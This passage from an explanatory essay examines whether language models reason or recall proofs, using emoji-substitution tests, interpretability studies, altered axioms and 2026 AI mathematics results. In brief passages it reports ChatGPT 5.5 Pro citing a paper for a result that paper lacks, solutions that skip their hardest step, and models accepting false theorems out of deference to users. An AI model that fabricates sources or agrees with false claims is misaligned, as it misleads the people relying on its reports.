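However, the labels were not completely abstract. The researchers compared the early heads' outputs across prompts and found that the similarities correlated with both the pattern expected for labels (0.56) and the pattern expected for tokens (0.24). Which emoji is used could therefore still affect a step in which the model mostly treats it as a placeholder.

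### Training on varied symbols

A network seems more likely to develop such labels if its training data uses many tokens in varied roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same type of puzzle. They shifted the internal state at the end of the example from the ABA average to the ABB average, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the other pattern. This "flip rate" was 0% for networks trained with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more.

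In another experiment, the researchers allowed some tokens to appear only as A or only as B during training. The flip rate was 98% when no tokens had a fixed role and almost zero when all did. With 100 tokens in fixed roles, networks solved ordinary puzzles but failed when the researchers swapped the roles. Networks with larger vocabularies still solved the puzzles after the swap, probably because comparing tokens is easier than learning the role of each of thousands of tokens.

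An arrow in a logic text nearly always stands for an operator, so a model can predict a lot from the arrow itself without comparing it with anything else. But a large model is trained on many programming languages and systems of notation, which should encourage a more general method.

### Algebra in which symbols keep changing their meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a network on symbols with no fixed meaning. The problems came from groups, which are sets with an operation that combines two members and follows certain rules, such as adding hours on a clock. Each sequence contained 200 facts such as "kc = f", meaning that k combined with c gives f. The researchers assigned the 16 symbols at random for every sequence, so k might mean one hour in one sequence and five hours in the next.

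The network had only four layers, with eight attention heads in each. It became almost perfect at completing new facts, even when neither the fact nor its reversal (ck for kc) had appeared earlier in the sequence. The researchers then wrote sequences that one particular method could solve:

| Method | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100% | 100% |
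| Copy the reversed fact | 98% | 99% |
| Spot the identity, the member that changes nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Rule out impossible answers | 97% | 92% |
| Combine facts by associativity | 60% | 57% |

The researchers again used patching to find the parts responsible. They took an attention head's output from a sequence where copying would work and put it into one where copying wouldn't. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by an average of 0.91, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head raised it by 0.48 when only the reversed fact was available. When both the exact match and the reversed fact were present, the head attended to the exact match.

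The identity rule needs two heads. In "dp = ?", one head raises the scores of d and p. If an earlier fact such as "dc = c" shows that d is the identity, the other head, the copying head, lowers the score of d, leaving p as the answer. This is closer to applying a rule than to copying a string, because it works for any symbols.

Associativity, (xg)h = x(gh), is the property most like a proof with several steps. From gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, it follows that xy = z. The network got only about 60% of these problems right, but it had to answer immediately, whereas a model writing a proof can record intermediate results and refer back to them.

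The equals sign and the comma kept their meanings throughout, and the facts had no written operator. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can handle new variables than that it can handle a new symbol in place of the arrow.

### Where changed school problems go wrong

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, examined the internal workings of models that failed after small changes in wording. They used 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. The changed version gave people new names in 341 pairs and wrote numbers in a new format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", in the other 336. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model solved the original but not the changed version. The last column covers 60 of these failures per model.

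| Model | New names | New number formats | All pairs | Answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

These percentages leave out gains. Gains could have cancelled the losses from new names, but not Mistral's losses from new number formats. Mistral lost 63% of those problems, so it solved at most 37% of the changed versions, a drop of at least 26 points. That is surprisingly large for such a small change, so it would be worth checking that the program that extracted the answers worked equally well on both versions.

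The researchers found each layer's top prediction for the next token by applying the method normally used only on the last layer. When a model made an error, its predictions for the two versions began to differ at an earlier layer. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the predictions began to differ at layer 9.1 on average for pairs with an error and at layer 11.6 for the other pairs.

Han and colleagues then replaced the internal state at the changed words with the state from the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored most of Llama's answers but almost none of Mistral's or Qwen's. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while the other two models' failures are spread more widely.

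One weakness of this explanation is that replacing the changed words' states very early in the network is almost the same as giving the model the original problem, so it should usually get the right answer again. Qwen's 0 out of 60 may partly reflect the difficulty of aligning two texts whose words fall in different positions. The study also covers only one model from each family, so we can't tell whether other Llama or Qwen models would fail the same way.

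Patching could still be useful with emoji proofs. An experimenter could record a model's internal state at each arrow in the original version and insert it at the matching bicycle in the substituted version. If the model then wrote the proof correctly, its earlier errors probably began with how it represented the bicycle. Using an emoji that takes one token would avoid the problem of aligning the two versions.

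### From one step to a whole proof

*A Implies B* (2024), the study closest to modus ponens, examined how three models start a short proof. In one problem, the rules are that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. A and D are true, B is false, and the model has to determine whether C is true. A correct proof starts with A, so the model has to find the right rule and the right fact before it writes anything.

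In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found four groups of attention heads: one finds the rule, one moves that information to the place where the answer starts, one reads the facts, and one selects the answer. When they let 13 of these heads work normally and fixed all the others to their outputs for a different question, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the correct first token. When they left out any one of the four groups, it kept at most 17%.

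Such a mechanism might help with longer proofs. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reused some of the same attention heads when they needed a rule later in their answers. Each line a model writes also becomes part of its input, so it can repeat a one-step method many times. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same four mechanisms in four models across 11 types of logical rule, in problems with one or two steps.

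But none of these experiments uses a φ that stands for a long formula containing brackets. We also learn little from them about how a model chooses what to substitute into an axiom. The hard part of proving (P → P) is thinking to substitute (P → P) for ψ, and a model could apply every rule perfectly without ever thinking of it. *A Implies B* also kept the familiar word "implies".

Results from very small networks may not carry over to large ones. Three-layer networks trained on the problems in *A Implies B* solved them almost perfectly, but they combined steps that the larger models kept separate. Li and Webb's networks developed the early heads that label tokens, but not the middle and late heads that Yang and colleagues found in large models. Even the largest model in these studies, with 72 billion parameters, dates from 2024.

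### Rules and remembered strings in the same model

A model can use a general rule and remembered strings at the same time, because the parts of a transformer all add their results to the same list of numbers. The last layer turns this list into a score for every possible next token. In the original proof, the rule and the remembered string both raise the score of →. When 🚲 replaces →, the rule raises the score of 🚲, but the remembered string may still raise the score of →.

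Suppose the rule adds 6 to the score of the bicycle, the remembered string adds 2 to the score of the arrow, and no other token has a realistic chance. The probability of a bicycle is then

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e²) ≈ 98.2%.

That sounds safe, but the five-line proof of (P → P) has 18 places for an operator. The chance of getting a bicycle in all of them is 0.982¹⁸, or about 72%. So a model in which the rule is much stronger than the memory could still spoil more than a quarter of its proofs with an old arrow. (The scores are invented, and a real model's would vary from place to place.)

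Training does little to remove the remembered strings from a model, because they agree with the rule whenever a text uses standard notation and can be useful before the rule is reliable. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies first solved the puzzles using statistics about individual tokens, and developed abstract labels only after much more training. Todd and colleagues' network learned to copy facts before it became good at ruling out answers.

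When the researchers added a false fact, "kc = j", to a sequence that already contained "kc = f", the algebra network's copying head raised the scores of both j and f. Both facts were in the prompt, but the scores would combine in the same way if a rule conflicted with a memory from training.

An experimenter could look for that contest in an emoji proof by measuring how much each head raises the scores of → and 🚲 wherever an operator is due. The experimenter could then switch off the heads that favour →. If the model wrote correct emoji proofs more often as a result, and switching off other heads did not have the same effect, memory of the old notation had probably been interfering.

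## What do a drop and the absence of a drop show about reasoning?

Neither result settles the question by itself. A model may do worse with emoji because the new text is harder to read or because the test has a fault. It may do just as well because it translates the emoji back into the usual symbols and recalls the proof. The argument behind a substitution test has three premises:

1. The two versions have the same logic, so a proof of one becomes a proof of the other.
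2. A model that derives its proofs from the stated rules does equally well on both.
3. A model that recalls its proofs does worse on the substituted version.

Premise 2 rules out a model that only derives if accuracy falls, and premise 3 rules out a model that only recalls if accuracy doesn't fall. Premise 1 is a fact of logic, provided the experimenter changes the symbols consistently and one-to-one. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about how models behave, and either could be false.

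*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) states premise 2 bluntly for a related test, in which six models answered reworded exam questions: "A purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop." Even if that were true, a drop would show only that the model isn't *purely* reasoning-based. For example, a model that derives nine steps in ten and recalls the tenth could also show a drop.

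How much we learn from a drop depends on how likely it would be either way. Suppose a clear drop has a 90% chance of appearing if a model mostly recalls, and a 30% chance if it mostly derives but handles new symbols less well. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance of recall at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If good control versions reduce the 30% to 5%, the answer rises to about 95%. Now suppose there is no drop. The chance of recall is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or about 13%. But a stronger model might be able to translate the emoji back, so that it shows a drop only 40% of the time even if it recalls. In that case, the absence of a drop leaves the chance of recall at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, and we have learned almost nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

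### People lose marks too

Premise 2 seems to be false for people. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling in 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Experts decided which letters could be swapped without destroying the patterns. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" has four forms, depending on the word's last vowel. Vowels that take the same form, such as *e* and *i*, therefore have to be replaced by vowels that also share a form.

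The researchers gave 172 people without special training one of six fairly easy puzzles, randomly assigning each person the original or the changed spelling. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the changed spelling (p = 0.041, one-sided test). After adjusting for which puzzle each person received, the estimated drop was 5.8 points (p = 0.059). Very few of these people can have known Warlpiri or Umbrian, so they had little to recall. Those given the changed spelling also seem to have spent less time on their puzzle (p = 0.071), so part of the drop may come from giving up sooner.

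Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the same steps still solved the puzzles after the spellings were changed. But both found the new versions harder and "disorienting" because they knew the original spellings. Of everyone in the study, they are the most like a logician reading a proof with bicycle emoji in place of arrows.

On the same six puzzles, language models lost 12.8 points on average, about twice as much as people. Khouja and colleagues take this as support for the view that models benefit from having seen the languages before. The results for the individual puzzles make that comparison look weaker:

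| Puzzle | Expected score from guessing | Change for people (points) | Change for models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligurian | 29% | +2 | −28 |
| Warlpiri | 21% | +5 | −19 |
| Kabyle | 5% | −16 | −4 |
| Umbrian | 0% | −7 | −11 |
| Tariana | 0% | −7 | −10 |
| Amele | 0% | −12 | −5 |

All of the extra loss comes from the two puzzles where guessing scores highest. On the Ligurian puzzle, people scored below the guessing rate in both versions, so they had no real success to lose. On the other four puzzles, people lost about 10 points on average and models about 8. Only 13 to 15 people tried each version of each puzzle, too few to show that people cope worse than models, but the result does undermine the claim that models cope twice as badly. The paper's main text also gives different averages for models on these puzzles, 45% and 37%, and reports that reasoning models lost 5.8 points, about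 the same as people.

Across all 82 puzzles, the best models' scores fell from about 59% to 48%. Memory of the puzzles can't explain the whole drop, because it was about as large on five puzzles that the Olympiad had not yet put online. Knowledge of the languages probably explains part of it, because the drop was very large for some widely spoken ones (59 points for Japanese, averaged over the models). A model can use knowledge of Welsh, for example, to translate "A doctor went to Wales" without working out the puzzle.

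Something similar can happen in propositional calculus. A model may never have seen a particular theorem but still know a great deal about implication, most of it learned from texts that use arrows. If it loses access to this knowledge when an emoji replaces the arrow, its accuracy will fall even though it never recalled a proof. The three premises don't account for such a model, because it neither works from the stated rules alone nor repeats what it has seen.

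An experimenter could give both versions of an emoji proof to people who know logic and compare the model's drop with theirs instead of with zero. No published study seems to have done this.

### When the questions are at fault

In October 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test made from school arithmetic problems. When they added a clause with an irrelevant number to each problem, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They argued that models match patterns instead of reasoning. A re-run in March 2026 suggests another explanation, that many such clauses could reasonably affect the answer.

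Apple never released the problems with the added clauses, so the re-run needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and passed only 117. For example, it passed a clause stating that four of the boys have sisters among the girls, which doesn't change any of the counts. It rejected a clause giving a different weight for the same bags last season, which a solver might think they were supposed to use.

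The re-run reproduced the original study's large drop when all the clauses were included. With only the 117 clauses that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

The set of 117 is small, so a loss of a few points could still be real. The new clauses may also be easier to ignore than Apple's. Claude Opus, as a second judge, passed 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 passed 12%. The two agreed only modestly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the drop vanished with either selection. It would be more of a problem if a language model acting as judge rejected exactly the clauses that mislead language models, whether or not they would mislead a careful person, because the filtering itself would then remove part of the drop. Human judges would avoid this.

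Adding a clause changes what the problem says, so it isn't symbol substitution. But a substitution test can have the same kind of fault, for example when two operators share an emoji or a checker looks for a name that isn't in the prompt. Anyone who finds a large drop should read the failed problems before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

### What notation does for a reader

A model that pays attention to notation may be reading the mathematics as its writer intended. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) argues that people write mathematics for other people and convey information by choosing between equivalent forms. For example, 3x + 9 equals 3(x + 3), but a writer who chooses the second form probably wants the reader to notice the common factor.

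One experiment tested whether GPT-4o is influenced by the order of an equation's two sides, which makes no logical difference. The model received an equation, wrote a school word problem for it, and then tried to recover the equation from the word problem. It recovered the equation with its sides in the original order 52% of the time and with the sides swapped only 0.2% of the time, so the order had clearly influenced the word problems.

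Trained mathematicians respond to how an equation is written too. Boguraev and colleagues took ten rules and short proofs from a study in which Mirin and Dawkins showed expert mathematicians equations in unnatural orders to see whether they would object. The mathematicians were also surprised to see f and g in the product rule for derivatives, where they expected f(x) and g(x).

Boguraev and colleagues put the expressions in each example into every possible order and measured the surprisal of each version under four small models. Surprisal is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. In nine of the ten examples, the models clearly preferred the natural order. This preference largely remained when the researchers replaced the variables and some of the terms with emoji.

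This is a rare case of emoji in real proofs, but signs such as + and = kept their usual form, and the models didn't have to prove anything. The models may also have preferred the natural order partly because each expression in a well-ordered proof repeats much of the previous one, so it is easier to predict by copying. Still, they can't have memorized those emoji strings, so memorization doesn't fully explain their preference.

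If notation guides thought, a good reasoner may do worse without it. Someone who sees (P → Q) and (Q → R) thinks of a chain at once, while someone who sees frogs, cacti and bicycles may take longer. A valid derivation is still possible, though, because the prompt contains the axioms and the rule, and a step that fits none of them is wrong in any notation. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore a good excuse for not finding a proof, but a poor one for presenting an invalid step as valid. Counting these two kinds of failure separately would help.

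A model may write an invalid step even when it has the rule. The models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested in familiar notation often rejected their own faulty steps when shown them in isolation, and even rated such small problems as trivial. The researchers point out that a human beginner who hadn't grasped the rule would tend to make the mistake in both settings. An experimenter could show a model its own faulty emoji step in isolation, first in emoji and then in standard notation. If the model rejects the step both times, it can apply the rule to the new symbols, and something else about writing the whole proof caused the error.

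### Translating back

Premise 3 is false if a model can recognize 🚲 as implication, recall the usual proof and write it out in the new symbols. Golikov and colleagues told models to recover the original problem first, so a high score on their test shows that a model can decode a problem and solve it, but not that it can work in the altered notation.

Translating between emoji and standard symbols takes skill, especially without a key, but it is a different skill from finding a proof. Stronger models are presumably better at translating, so the absence of a drop in performance is weaker evidence that today's leading models derive their proofs than it would have been for Claude 3 Opus, which lost many steps when a spade replaced a standard symbol.

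A model might also give the new symbols meaning as it works. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a reasoning model on planning puzzles whose actions had obscure new names. As the model worked through a puzzle, its internal representations of these actions came to reflect what each action does. Inserting the later representations at an early stage raised accuracy, which suggests that they help the model solve the puzzles. This may still be a kind of translation, if the representation of a renamed action ends up close to that of the familiar one.

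### Changing an axiom

To tell derivation from translation and recall, an experimenter can alter the axioms so that the remembered proof no longer works. Take the emoji version of the five-line proof, and replace axiom 7, (φ 🚲 (ψ 🚲 φ)), with

- Axiom 7′: (φ 🚲 (ψ 🚲 ψ)).

Only the last letter is different. The second line of the old proof, (🐸 🚲 ((🐸 🚲 🐸) 🚲 🐸)), is no longer an instance of the axiom, because the two formulas after the first bicycle would have to be the same. A model that recalls the old proof will probably write this line anyway and cite axiom 7′. But the theorem still has a proof, and it's shorter:

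| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) | Axiom 7′, with 🐸 for φ and ψ |
| 2 | ((🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) | Axiom 7′, with line 1 for φ and 🐸 for ψ |
| 3 | (🐸 🚲 🐸) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |

These three lines also appear in the old proof, so a grader who only looks for matching lines would give a recalled proof full marks. The grader also has to check the justifications.

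The new axiom is true under the usual meaning of implication, since ψ always implies ψ. If a model reads the bicycle as an arrow, the axiom therefore conflicts only with the remembered proof. If the experimenter had chosen a false axiom, the model might have failed because it rejected the axiom as false.

Running both sets of axioms in both notations gives four versions. This is how a model could arrive at a correct proof in each:

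| | Original axioms | Altered axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notation | recall or derivation | derivation |
| Emoji | derivation, or translation followed by recall | derivation |

If a model does well with emoji and the original axioms, but keeps inserting the old second line when the axiom changes, it is probably translating the emoji back and recalling the standard proof. If it succeeds in all four cases, it can follow the rules it has been given, at least for proofs this short. A model could also misread 7′ as 7, because the two look so similar. Asking it to copy the axioms first would catch some of these errors.

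An experimenter could instead alter the goal so that it has no proof. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) did something similar in ordinary mathematical prose by turning theorems from 2025 competitions into false statements. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. But a model may do this because it is too ready to accept what the user says, rather than because it remembers the proof of the true theorem. The altered axiom is a cleaner test because the request remains reasonable.

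### How models handle altered rules

Nobody seems to have run this test on emoji proofs, but similar tests in arithmetic, logic and physics show that models do rely on what they already know. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of simple sums, for example by making + mean multiplication, and models had to infer the new rule from solved examples. A control version replaced the operators with meaningless capital letters, as in 5 A 4. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96% right with the letters but only 29% when familiar operators had swapped meanings. With 512 examples, it got almost everything right with the letters and about 45% with the swapped operators.

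This model learned new symbols easily but had trouble ignoring the old meanings of familiar ones. That is mildly encouraging for emoji tests, because a frog emoji has no old mathematical meaning to ignore. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their findings concern arithmetic and may not extend to proofs. Models also did much better when the prompt stated the rule, as it would in an emoji proof that included its axioms. With the rule stated and no examples, GPT-5 scored 84% across all nine kinds of change.

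About 20% of the altered sums had the same answer as before, since 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. A model that ignored the new rule would therefore still score about 20%. Researchers who alter an axiom should likewise check that the old proof fails under the new axiom.

An example from digital logic uses operators closer to those in a proof. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, told models that AB means A + B, where + is "or", and asked them to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ is "not A". Under the new definition, this is A or B or not-A or B, which is always true, so the answer is 1. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is correct only if AB has its usual meaning, "A and B". Claude Haiku 4.5 got this question right but rejected a new definition in another. Judging by the scores, there were only seven questions with new definitions, and the three models made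 four errors between them. This shows that recent models can make such mistakes, but not how often they do.

Other researchers keep the symbols and change the problem so that a familiar method stops working. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), every model did worse on 279 hard competition problems after such changes, and many errors came from applying the old method. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) moves physics problems outside the conditions where a well-known formula holds. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost between 12 and 32 points on one set of problems. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had no detectable loss on another set. Longer thinking helped some models and hurt others.

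Altered problems can be flawed too. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) rewrote 500 competition problems under rules such as "addition happens before multiplication", then dropped 28 that had no solution. In a similar test, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 problems and judged about 95% solvable. If 5% of the altered problems have no answer, even a perfect reasoner will lose 5 percentage points.

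### Problems with unpublished proofs

Researchers can also guard against recall by keeping the standard notation and using theorems whose proofs nobody has published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten such problems from research mathematicians, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. In May and June 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built on public models. At least two expert referees assessed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

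Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed only minor revisions. The best system solved six, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. These scores probably understate what the systems could do on typical problems of this kind, because the organizers had first tried the problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none had solved any of the ten.

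Keeping the proofs unpublished prevented the systems from recalling a complete solution, but not from reusing similar proofs. One problem, by Richard Schwartz, resembled another he had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof, and some kept his terminology and even his labels B, T, D and H. A model might do the same on a smaller scale with an emoji proof, recognizing the familiar argument despite the changed symbols and reusing it. The systems could also download papers during the test, so they may have looked the proof up instead of remembering it.

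Other solutions were harder to explain in this way. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. Systems also found new arguments for two more problems, though even these used known tools, as mathematicians' arguments do. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that one successful strategy had already occurred to the people who wrote the problem, but they had found it too tedious to pursue.

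ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to prove one theorem by citing an earlier paper for a result that was essentially the theorem itself, but the paper contains no such result. Referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. A system that writes the outline of a convincing proof without its central step has learned what proofs look like, and readers can easily mistake the outline for a derivation.

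First Proof uses new theorems in familiar notation, whereas an emoji test keeps the theorems familiar and changes the notation. The two tests therefore control for different things, and a model could do well on either one and badly on the other.

### The new theorems of 2026

AI systems have since solved much harder problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been one of the most important open questions in group theory. A few days later, the mathematician Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all the most famous problems solved by AI had been settled by counterexamples, although models could also prove difficult statements. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, became an exception on November 20, when Levent Alpöge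 of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

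The problems were still open, so no model could have recalled any of these solutions as a whole. The broad claim that language models only repeat proofs from their training data is therefore false. The models may have recombined known steps, but mathematicians do the same in most proofs, and choosing which steps to combine is much of the work of finding a proof.

These results are much less informative about notation. Lean's keywords and logical operators are familiar to a model trained on Lean code, so a model could depend on them heavily and still prove new theorems. A Lean proof of 17 million lines almost certainly introduces many new definitions, and the model had to use their names correctly without having seen them in training. That is some evidence that it can handle new names, but not that it could handle replacements for familiar symbols, such as a bicycle emoji in place of the arrow.

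A finished proof also doesn't show how often the model failed along the way. If each attempt at a step has a probability p of success and Lean rejects every invalid attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that has a 2% chance of completing a proof step on each attempt has a 99.996% chance of completing it at least once in 500 independent attempts. If strange notation halved the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance of at least one success would still be 99.3%, but the model's accuracy on a test that allowed one attempt per problem would fall by half. An experimenter could measure how much such a model depends on notation by giving it the same Lean theorems with ordinary and substituted symbols and comparing how many attempts it needs.
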